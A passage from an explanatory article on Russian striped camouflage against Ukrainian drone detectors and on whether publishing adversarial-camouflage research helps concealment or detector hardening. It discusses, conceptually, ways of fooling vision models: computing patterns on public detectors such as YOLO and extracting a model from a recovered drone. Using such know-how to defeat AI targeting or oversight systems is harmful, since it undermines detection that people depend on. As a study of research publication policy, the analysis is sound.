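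| Simplest remedy | Training on attacked images | Training on pictures of the new paint |

Narrow training probably makes unfamiliar paint more effective. De Cubber said military models have to stay tightly constrained, because a model trained to find military buses shouldn't also report school buses. A model that relies on green paint to tell them apart will do badly when the paint changes.

De Cubber also said that patterns missing from a drone's training data would "certainly" affect its detector, though the effect may be small. In Xie and colleagues' tests, a texture that merely matched the surroundings lowered YOLOv8's score for a simulated vehicle but raised it for a toy truck. Unfamiliar paint costs little to try, but its designer can't know the result without testing it on the enemy's detector or a very similar one.

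### Did the painters use published research?

RFE/RL, The War Zone and The Economist don't identify any published study as the source of either disguise. The Economist's article, which Infobae carried in Spanish, compares the striped trucks with the turtle that a classifier took for a rifle. It also mentions road stickers that made a Tesla steer into the opposite lane. Humphreys told the magazine that the disguises in Ukraine work on the same principle, because they hide expected features behind unexpected ones. The similarity doesn't show that anyone in Russia read the papers.

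The dates also don't show whether the Russians took the idea from published work. Scientists had been publishing computed patterns for years before the tyres appeared, and the *Proceedings* article had urged the US Navy in 2022 to revive dazzle paint against Chinese recognition systems. But the British navy first painted ships this way in 1917, so a Russian officer could have got the idea from a book on naval history. Someone who knew only that the drones used AI could also have decided to make the trucks look strange.

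Stronger evidence that the stripes drew on published research would be a Russian document, a statement from a designer, or a close match between the paint and a published pattern. Researchers could also copy the stripes from photographs onto a simulated truck and run public detectors on it. If the real stripes lowered the detectors' scores far more than hundreds of random stripe patterns did, someone had probably computed them. If they performed about the same as the random patterns, that would suggest that nobody had computed them, or that whoever did had used a very different model.

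### Human operators and thermal cameras

A person will easily recognise a striped truck as a truck. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian government initiative for military technology, told RFE/RL that drone strikes are "always authorized by a human". Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* says that Hornet operators can confirm or change the targets the software suggests. According to Lrytas, the Ukrainian outlet Defence Express expected the paint to have at most a slight psychological effect on an operator who already had the truck in view.

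The paint might still prevent the operator from ever looking at the truck. Suppose the software flags 80% of ordinary trucks but only 40% of striped ones. An operator who supervises several drones and checks only their alerts will miss 60% of the striped trucks instead of 20%. An operator who watches one drone's video throughout might spot 90% of trucks without help. If the operator and the software miss trucks independently, only 6% of striped trucks will escape both, compared with 2% of ordinary ones. The War Zone also wrote that the paint was probably meant to work during the search, before anyone has chosen a target.

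Some drones also use AI for the final approach. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes the Lupynis, made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, whose onboard computer takes over for the last 500 metres. At 100 km/h, that distance would take about 18 seconds. Paint could cause a miss if the software has to keep recognising a truck during that time. But software that only follows whatever the operator selected doesn't need to identify it, and bold stripes might make it easier to follow.

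Some experts have suggested that the Hornet can find and strike targets entirely by itself, but Brave1's statement seems to rule this out in practice. The Economist wrote that people still fly most combat drones remotely, but expected AI to take over more of the work as the number of drones grows. Ukraine aimed to produce 10 million drones in 2026. The paint would become more useful if there were too few operators to watch all the drones' video.

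Thermal cameras are a more basic problem for the painters because they detect heat from the engine and body. Branka Marijan, a researcher at Project Ploughshares in Canada, expected the paint to offer very little protection against a drone that relies mainly on thermal imaging. In TNO's 2024 experiments, a pattern computed for visible light had little effect on infrared footage, which supports her view. Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, added that much depends on how a drone combines its cameras and whether the paint lowers the truck's heat signature.

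The paint may therefore help mainly by day. A project manager at the Ukrainian drone maker TAF Industries told RBC-Ukraine in October 2026 that night reconnaissance relies entirely on thermal cameras, and that these had become more affordable. Unlike paint, tyres can change the aircraft's infrared image as well as its visible one, because they physically cover it.

Ukrainian analysts cited by the news agency UNIAN called the paint practically pointless. They said dazzle paint had worked on large ships at long range by misleading people using optical rangefinders, and that machine vision works on entirely different principles. This is a good objection to the historical comparison, but it doesn't answer Humphreys's argument, because a detector can fail on an unfamiliar truck even if the stripes don't distort anyone's sense of its speed or distance. One of the Russian bloggers who reported the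 paint also thought it unlikely to affect modern algorithms, but wrote that this would only become clear in combat.

### Retraining and its risk to civilians

Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands Ukraine's 422nd drone regiment, promised that his troops would keep hitting the trucks, whether the Russians painted them as zebras, ostriches or rhinos. Realitatea's *Rusia scoate de la naftalină o tactică veche* reports that he said the paint wouldn't hinder them at all. Brave1's spokesman told RFE/RL that the Russians were "continuously testing new camouflage" and that Ukraine was continuously adapting too, but refused to discuss details. Brave1 later told The Economist that Ukraine was adapting faster.

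Neither Kolesnyk nor Brave1 gave any figures or said how long an update takes. Both also have good reason to sound confident, since admitting that the stripes worked would encourage Russia to paint more trucks.

Humphreys thought retraining would require thousands of images of painted trucks, after which Russia could change the pattern and make retraining necessary again. The swirls that appeared soon after the stripes may be an early example of such a change, or a different unit may have painted them.

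Developers may not need to wait for thousands of sightings, because The War Zone notes that they can train models quickly in a digital environment. They could take correctly labelled pictures of Russian trucks and recolour the trucks with many kinds of stripes and swirls. After training on enough of these, the model should rely less on colour and more on shape, and might then recognise trucks in patterns that nobody has yet painted. The War Zone is unsure how hard it would be to prepare for every possible pattern. RAND's radar detector recovered almost completely after retraining, but the reflectors were in the same position on every vehicle.

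A bold pattern can also help a drone find a vehicle. The War Zone points out that developers could train a drone to look for the stripes, because nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. The disguise would then serve as a marker, much as computed patches did for Van Etten's patch finder, and operators would know that a painted truck was military.

This would make mistakes more dangerous. In the article carried by Modern Ghana, Marijan warned that a system trained too heavily on one pattern might flag harmless lookalikes, such as a civilian van's logo or a printed design on a wall. A model that ignores colour loses one of the main ways to tell a military truck from a civilian one of the same shape.

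Even a small error rate matters on roads that civilians use. Suppose 500 civilian vehicles pass for every striped truck, and the retrained model detects 90% of the striped trucks but also flags 1% of the civilian vehicles. For every 10 striped trucks, it will raise 9 correct alerts and 50 false ones, so about 85% of its alerts will be for civilian vehicles. A careful operator can reject the false alerts, but one who has several drones and a few seconds for each decision may miss some, and a fully autonomous drone would have no operator to check them.

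### How much protection do the stripes give?

None of the reports on the tyres or the stripes gives a measured effect. Tochnyi's figure of 130 strikes in May doesn't show whether the stripes work, because it covers all supply vehicles, nobody has said how many were striped, and it leaves out the trucks that got through. A video of a burning striped truck would show that the paint can fail, but the paint might still have halved the risk to other striped trucks.

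A proper comparison would need to follow painted and unpainted trucks on the same roads, at the same times of day. Suppose that drones hit 10% of ordinary trucks per journey and 5% of striped ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical confidence, an analyst would need about 430 journeys of each kind:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.95) / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 430

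The Russian army could compare loss rates for painted and unpainted trucks in its own convoys, although commanders might skew the comparison by painting the trucks on the most dangerous routes first. Ukraine could find out more quickly whether the paint affects its detection software by measuring how often the software flags painted trucks in recorded video. Each side would have a reason to keep the result secret.

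### Which models do the drones use?

If the Hornet or the Lupynis runs a retrained version of a public detector, Russia could do better than guess with stripes. Developers often keep most layers of a public model and retrain only the last few, as Tsybulia and Volokyta explain. An opponent who knew the original model could download it and have most of the drone's detector. That is much closer to full white-box knowledge than knowing only that the drone uses AI, though it is still incomplete. The opponent could compute a pattern on the public version and expect it to transfer to the drone's detector better than one computed on an unrelated model.

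Public statements about these drones don't establish whether those in the field use detectors derived from public models, and the popularity of such models isn't enough reason to assume that they do. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, told NPR that his company's software uses simple tools to recognise images and is very different from the AI in data centres or in a self-driving Tesla. This could describe either a small public detector such as YOLO or one that the company built itself. TAF Industries says that its software highlights objects whose outline resembles vehicles or hidden positions. Lrytas describes the Hornet's training footage but doesn't name the model.

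Crashed drones and missiles may give Russia a more direct source of information. The War Zone reported in 2023 that the Russians had recovered a largely intact Storm Shadow cruise missile and were particularly interested in its seeker. A drone that recognises targets on board carries its detection model. If the memory survives and isn't well encrypted, whoever recovers the drone could extract the whole model and compute a pattern against that exact version. The pattern might become less effective when Ukraine updates the model. The reports don't describe Russia doing this, and the crude-looking stripes give no sign of it.

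### Painted ships and soldiers made of plastic

Russia kept experimenting after the first striped trucks. By July 2026, according to The Economist, some Russian drones also had dazzle paint, presumably to make them harder for Ukrainian interceptor drones to identify. Photographs from Kronstadt, dated 22 August, show two small Baltic Fleet warships with hulls painted to look like the front of a building and a quayside. According to Volný's *Ruská Baltská flotila maskuje lodě jako „domy s okny“* (2026), their gun turrets have tiger stripes, other ships of the fleet have zebra stripes, and no one has verified the effect in combat.

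Painting a ship as a building is meant to make the detector recognise something familiar and harmless, whereas stripes make a truck look like nothing in particular. The painted building would be most convincing beside a real quay and much less so at sea.

In November 2026, Russian troops were also putting out fake soldiers. UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* (2026), which relays a report in The Moscow Times, describes pickup trucks with uniformed mannequins and mock machine guns along supply roads, set up to imitate the mobile teams that shoot at drones. Russian bloggers said Ukraine was now using a newer drone, the Hornet-2, which can identify targets on its own. UNN considers the mannequins a likely response to it but says there is no reliable data on whether they work.

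Mannequins need to resemble the soldiers in the drone's training data as closely as possible, while striped trucks need to differ as much as possible from the trucks in it. This makes a detector hard for Ukraine's developers to tune, because accepting more odd-looking trucks may also mean accepting more decoys, and being stricter about decoys may mean missing more of the painted trucks. A thermal camera can help with both, because a running engine stays warm under any paint and a plastic soldier gives off no body heat.

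## Whether a published attack helps hiding or hardening more

The six cases differ in what became public, who could use it and what else those users needed. The effects in this table come from experiments on detectors that the researchers chose.

| Case | What became public | Who could use it | What else they needed | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgian patch and its Dutch version, 2019–2020 | Both methods, and code for the Belgian patch | Armies with people or aircraft to hide; owners of detectors | To hide: a detector like the opponent's, and a print that works outdoors. To harden: time to retrain | Thys and colleagues: people detected fell from 100% to 26%. Adhikari and colleagues: average precision for aircraft fell to 5.6% |
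| Chinese whole-vehicle textures, from 2021 | Methods and results | Armies with vehicles to hide; owners of detectors | To hide: a 3D model of the vehicle and an accurate paint job. To harden: time to retrain | Wang and colleagues: YOLOv5 found the car in 32% of simulated pictures instead of 92%, and in 65% of toy photographs instead of 100% |
| RAND's tests, 2022 | Results, including failures | Planners on both sides | To harden: attacked images for retraining | Zhang and colleagues: no Jeep hidden in the desert; a radar detector's mAP fell from 57% to 32%, then recovered to 56% after retraining |
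| IQT Labs' patch finder, 2022 | Code, patches and scores | Mainly armies that search for vehicles | Pictures from their own cameras | Van Etten: F1 for vehicles fell from 0.55 to 0.38; F1 for the patches was 0.68 |
| DARPA's tools, 2021 | Attacks, defences and a test platform | Any army with a detector; camouflage designers | A model to test, computing power and skilled staff | No figure for a military detector |
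| Russian tyres and stripes, 2023–2026 | Photographs | Ukrainian developers; other armies with trucks to hide | To harden: labelled pictures for retraining | None |

Most of these results come from stored or simulated images and a detector that never changed. RAND's radar test followed a detector through an attack and retraining, but the attacker never got to respond. The figures therefore can't show which effect is larger in a war, where both sides keep responding.

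In the Russian case, the painters published nothing, and the photographs came from other people. A disguise is useful only in front of the enemy's cameras, so an army can't keep a pattern secret for long once the pattern is in use. It can keep the method for computing the next pattern secret much longer.

### Who would have had the knowledge anyway?

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked when publishing AI research helps people misuse a technology more than it helps others defend against that misuse. The year before, OpenAI had delayed the full release of GPT-2, a model that generates text, because it feared misuse. Critics of the delay drew on arguments from computer security, where researchers usually publish a flaw once the program's maker has had time to fix it. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that those arguments apply to AI.

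They count only what a publication adds. A paper gives little to attackers who would have found the method anyway or who can't apply it. The largest gains go to those in between, in what they call a "Goldilocks zone" of capability. They draw this zone as a curve without figures. The table illustrates it with invented figures for each army's chance of being able to use a camouflage method.

| Army | Without the paper | With the paper | Gain |
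|---|---|---|---|
| Major power with its own AI laboratories | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| Smaller army with a few engineers | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Militia with no engineers | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Releasing the code with the paper would mostly help less capable groups. A major power can rebuild the program from the paper alone, but the code might raise the militia's chance of success from 0.05 to 0.30.

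China and the United States belong near the top of this table. Researchers at a Chinese military academy were computing whole-vehicle textures about two and a half years after the Belgian paper, so they could probably have worked out a flat patch themselves. Money is no great obstacle for smaller armies, because the Dutch team's patterns were cheap to compute. They are more likely to lack people who know the method, and a paper can partly make up for that.

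A researcher might argue that someone else would soon publish the same attack. RAND counted thousands of papers on such attacks between 2013 and 2020, so a researcher could make this argument about almost any single paper. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this excuse and tell researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That is a good question for a journal or a conference, but a Dutch laboratory can't decide for a Chinese one. Anyone assessing what a past paper changed still has to consider what others would have published.

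Knowledge about defence can also help an attacker. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of Grover, a model that University of Washington researchers built to generate and detect fake news. When the team removed the articles that Grover's detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless the detector was trained on many of them. A camouflage designer with a copy of a patch finder could likewise discard every pattern the finder detects and print the rest. Shevlane and Dafoe see this as a reason not to release detection systems freely.

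### Is there a fix, and can it spread quickly?

A published attack can warn defenders of a weakness or help them find a remedy. The warning is worth much less now than when few people knew of the problem. *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* acknowledges that its findings could be misused, but says it is vital that researchers know about the weaknesses in current models. When it appeared in December 2024, DARPA had already been funding work on the subject for about five years. The paper's patterns and test images, which can help defenders find a remedy, are therefore a better reason to publish it than the warning.

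Shevlane and Dafoe then ask whether defenders can remove the weakness with a superficial change or whether it is part of the system's foundations. For camouflage, both are partly true, because retraining can teach a detector to recognise one pattern, but nobody knows how to make it resist every pattern the same program could generate.

A fix also has to reach everyone who needs it. Software updates spread over the internet, but locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks with ones that had no master key. With camouflage, the hiding side does most of the physical work. The detector's owner can copy a new model to thousands of drones, while the opponent has to repaint its trucks one by one. This favours hardening, provided the owner can produce the new model quickly.

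Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication makes security worse in a significant fraction of AI cases. Their main reason was that AI often exploits social habits that are hard to change, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. With a truck detector, this reason applies mainly to the operators' habit of trusting the software.

Their framework has two other limits here. It separates people who misuse a technology from those who defend against it, but every army both hides its own forces and searches for the enemy's, and wouldn't consider its own hiding misuse. The framework also leaves out wider effects such as military instability. Hidden missile launchers might calm a crisis because they are more likely to survive a first strike, or make it worse because neither side knows what the other has near the border.

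### Why retraining differs from fixing a bug

In July 2022, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and Stanford's Cyber Policy Center held a workshop on flaws in AI models. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023) reports the workshop's findings and describes how these flaws differ from ordinary software bugs.

A model's flaws are usually harder to fix than bugs in ordinary software, where a programmer can usually find the faulty lines and replace them. The flaws come from the way the model's training data and training algorithm interact, so developers often can't predict them before training and can't test every possible input afterwards. Removing a flaw may require expensive retraining, make the model worse on ordinary inputs, or be impossible.

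Flaws may also change with every update or differ between versions of a model that users have adjusted. Suppose ten brigades retrain the same detector on their own footage. A pattern that fools one brigade's version may fail against the other nine, but the images used to repair that version may not repair the rest. If all ten used a single central model, one pattern could hide trucks from every brigade, but one update could fix the flaw for all of them.

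It is often unclear what counts as a flaw. The workshop's example is someone who wears sunglasses in front of a face-recognition camera, perhaps to fool it or perhaps only because of the sun. Mud on a truck is ambiguous in the same way. The detector's owner needs more varied training images in either case, but an army that records only deliberate attacks may overlook the simplest disguises.

Musser and colleagues expect developers to keep more models in use with known flaws and limit the damage rather than fix them. This seems likely for a drone unit with no other detector. A published weakness could then keep helping the opponent hide long after it is widely known.

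### The case for hardening, and for hiding

People who expect publication to help hardening more can point out that the detector's owner, unlike the opponent, can test a published attack on the real model. Zhang and colleagues even say that an attack works only once if the owner discovers it, because training a model against a specific example is easy. For example, the team behind the turtle also altered flat images so that Google's cloud service mislabelled them, and according to MIT Technology Review's *Military artificial intelligence can be easily and dangerously fooled* (2019), Google then updated its model so that the images no longer fooled it.

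But the article gives no results for the updated model on new attacks. RAND's claim also covers only specific examples that the owner discovers. Broader defences have a poor record, and Tramèr's team, for example, broke thirteen of them.

The case that published attacks help hiding more than hardening rests on how hard it is to secure a machine vision system fully. Waltzman and Szayna (2019), in *First, Manage Security Threats to Machine Learning*, wrote that operators may know what they programmed a system to learn but can't be sure what it has actually learned. Operators can therefore reduce its weaknesses but not eliminate them, and a camouflage designer needs to find only one that remains. Each new published method gives designers another way to search, and retraining the system on patterns they have already used may not protect it against the next pattern.

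Hiding is harder than this argument implies. A truck has to go undetected by every camera it passes, because a few detections may be enough to find it. A detector with many weaknesses can therefore still find most trucks. Some weaknesses also need no research to exploit. Waltzman and Szayna mention an experiment in which rotating a revolver made a vision system label it a mousetrap. Keeping papers on computed patterns secret wouldn't remove weaknesses like that.

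### The case that publication matters little

If an army lacks the enemy's detector and the pictures from the enemy's drones, one more paper makes little difference. RAND's advice that the Pentagon give priority to protecting its models' parameters and training data is consistent with this. Russia's stripes may not have depended on any paper.

Publication makes a detector recovered from a crashed drone more useful to whoever captures it, because the papers show how to compute a pattern that fools it. Keeping a detector secret may also protect it less than it seems to, since RAND's attacks on a classifier of tiny images worked nearly as well without inside knowledge.

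The view that publication matters little fits the record so far, since none of the six cases includes a computed pattern that hid a vehicle in a war. The view may fit less well as more drones with onboard detectors crash behind enemy lines.

### How fast an army can respond

Retraining can make a particular pattern useless, so whether a published attack helps hiding or hardening more depends largely on how soon retraining happens. Zhang and colleagues describe the process with the "observe-orient-decide-act" loop, which the American strategist John Boyd devised to explain how fighters adapt to each other.

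| Stage | What the detector's owner does | RAND's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Observe and orient | Discovers that something is fooling the software | Highly variable; depends on luck, spot checks or statistical alerts |
| Decide | Develops an update, other countermeasures or new tactics | Days to weeks |
| Act | Distributes the update and trains personnel | Hours for software, weeks for people |

Discovery is the most uncertain stage, because the detector raises no alert for a truck it misses. Suppose the software sets aside 10,000 images a day as empty, and 20 of them show a disguised truck. An analyst who checks 50 at random will find one about every ten days. Checking 100 would cut the average wait to five days. A statistical alert might be quicker. It could flag a busy road where the number of trucks the software reports suddenly halves, although the enemy may simply have changed its route.

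RAND cites as a precedent electronic warfare in the Second World War, when the Allies and the Axis kept finding ways to defeat each other's radio and radar. Zhang and colleagues conclude from it that a military needs to quickly recognise when the enemy has defeated a device, withdraw it and issue a replacement. The comparison is useful, but a fooled detector may be harder to notice than a jammed radar. Jamming often fills a radar screen with obvious interference, while a detector that misses a truck shows what looks like an empty road. Withdrawing the detector may also be impractical if, as the workshop expected, owners keep flawed models running.

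Publishing an attack can help defenders respond sooner by telling analysts what to look for. The owner of a vision model may even be able to retrain it before an enemy uses the attack. Zhang and colleagues note that, unlike new cyberattacks, most developments in this field appear openly in academic papers. They recommend that the Pentagon follow the papers, record what each attack requires and try to reproduce it. They reproduced many attacks but failed with others, and suspected that some published results were "cherry-picked examples". An army that prepared for every published attack would therefore waste some effort on attacks that don't work.

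### A simple model of concealment

A simple model can show how the two effects of publication compete. Its numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real army. The average number of days of useful concealment from one pattern is

C = p × D

where p is the chance that the pattern works on the opponent's detector, and D is the number of days until the opponent retrains it. Suppose that without publication p is 0.2 and D is 30, so C is 6 days. A paper then raises p to 0.3, but the opponent also reads it and retrains in 15 days. C falls to 4.5 days, so publication has helped hardening more.

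The result reverses if retraining speeds up less. With p at 0.3, the two effects cancel out when D is 20 days, and publication helps hiding more when D is longer. The table shows C after publication for other values, for comparison with the original 6 days.

| Chance that the pattern works | Retraining after 15 days | After 20 days | After 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.3 | 4.5 | 6.0 | 9.0 |
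| 0.4 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| 0.6 | 9.0 | 12.0 | 18.0 |

In general, publication helps hiding more than hardening if it multiplies p by a larger factor than it divides D by. A paper that only warns about a known pattern may leave p unchanged and cut D. A paper that greatly improves transfer to unfamiliar detectors may raise p and leave D unchanged, if the owners of those detectors have no good remedy.

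The model assumes that retraining works completely. Suppose instead that the pattern keeps a fraction r of its original chance after retraining, and the trucks carry it for 90 days:

C = p × D + r × p × (90 − D)

This gives a C of 6 + 12r days without publication and 4.5 + 22.5r days with it. The two are equal when r is about 0.14, so publication now helps hiding more if retraining leaves the pattern with more than a seventh of its original chance. Publication could still help hardening if it also improved the retraining. For example, if r were 0.3 without publication and 0.1 with it, C would fall from 9.6 days to about 6.8.

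The side that hides can also change its pattern. Suppose it repaints its trucks each time the opponent retrains, the retraining works completely, and the new paint takes R days. The trucks are then hidden for this share of the war:

C / (D + R)

If repainting takes 10 days, the share is 15% without publication and 18% with it, even though each pattern gives fewer days of concealment after publication. At 30 days both shares are 10%, and with slower repainting publication helps hardening more than hiding. An army that repaints quickly therefore gains more from a published method, because its opponent's faster retraining hurts it less. This assumes that every new pattern is as likely to work as the last. Van Etten's patch finder detected many patterns it hadn't been trained on, so a series of patterns from the same program might become less effective.

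### Which side relies more on machine vision?

A published hiding method does more harm to the side that finds more of its targets with machine vision, no matter who publishes it. Suppose two armies each find 100 enemy trucks a month. One finds 80 of them only because software flags them, and the other finds 20 that way. If both sides adopt a pattern that hides 30% of trucks from software, the first army misses 24 trucks and the second misses 6. A defence that undoes half of the pattern's effect lets the first army find 12 of its missed trucks and the second find 3.

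The army that relies more on software can also gain from publishing a defence. If it keeps the defence secret, it recovers 12 trucks and its rival none. If it publishes, its rival can use the defence too and recovers 3, so the lead shrinks to 9. But if outside researchers find faults and improve the defence until it undoes three-quarters of the attack's effect, the first army recovers 18 trucks and its rival 4.5, a lead of 13.5. In this example, publishing gives the first army a larger lead than secrecy once the improved defence undoes more than two-thirds of the effect, unless the rival learns from the paper how to get around it.

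The armies that collect the most images probably rely most on software, because they have too few people to look at every image. Michael Kanaan served in Afghanistan as a US Air Force intelligence officer and later led the Air Force's part in Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects in aerial images. He told MIT Technology Review that in Afghanistan "we spent too much time looking at the data" and not enough making decisions. Waltzman and Szayna warned that growing reliance on machine learning would make it a more important target for deception. They criticised the Pentagon for setting up a team in 2017 to spread the technology without explicitly telling the team to find ways to counter deception.

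Other factors matter besides reliance. An army with good thermal cameras may find many of the trucks that its ordinary detector misses, and an army with few vehicles has less use for a way to hide them.

### What researchers could publish

Researchers can choose how much to release. Shevlane and Dafoe list basic results, detailed results, code, data, trained models and easy-to-use tools as separate outputs, and suggest putting extra work into defensive tools to favour defenders. A camouflage team could publish its patterns with thousands of labelled pictures of vehicles wearing them, so that detector owners could retrain at once. This would take little extra work, because the team has already made most of the pictures. The team should be more careful about releasing a trained patch finder, because an opponent could use it to test new patterns.

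*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* shows that current practice is far from this kind of selection. The German team released its code, which is as useful for painting a truck as for training a detector. Releasing only pictures of the finished patterns would have favoured hardening more.

Delaying publication works well for ordinary software, where a researcher warns the maker and publishes perhaps a month later. If an army hears about a new pattern 30 days before publication and needs 15 days to retrain its detector, the detector will be ready when the paper appears. If retraining takes six months, a month's warning achieves little, and if no good remedy exists, the delay only postpones the problem.

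It is also unclear whom a researcher should warn. Waltzman and Szayna recommend confidential reporting and want to extend the international network of computer emergency teams. Such a network suits flaws that everyone wants to fix, but rival armies want each other's detectors to stay flawed. A researcher who warns one army first is in effect taking its side. Reporting within one country is more realistic, although some participants in the CSET and Stanford workshop said that industry and government had no networks for regularly sharing such information.

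The strongest case is for withholding only results on fielded systems. DARPA drew a similar line when it released GARD's general tools but restricted SABER's findings on particular vehicles. A researcher who finds a weakness in one army's drone can still report it privately to the owner. Many workshop participants also thought that transparency shouldn't include telling the public about every flaw. Nearly all the work in the six cases could still be published under this rule, since the researchers tested public models or ones they had trained themselves.

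A fielded drone may use a lightly retrained version of a public detector, so a paper about the public model could reveal a weakness in the drone without the researchers knowing. The drone's owner could prevent this by telling researchers which public models it uses, but if that information leaked, opponents would know which model to practise attacking.
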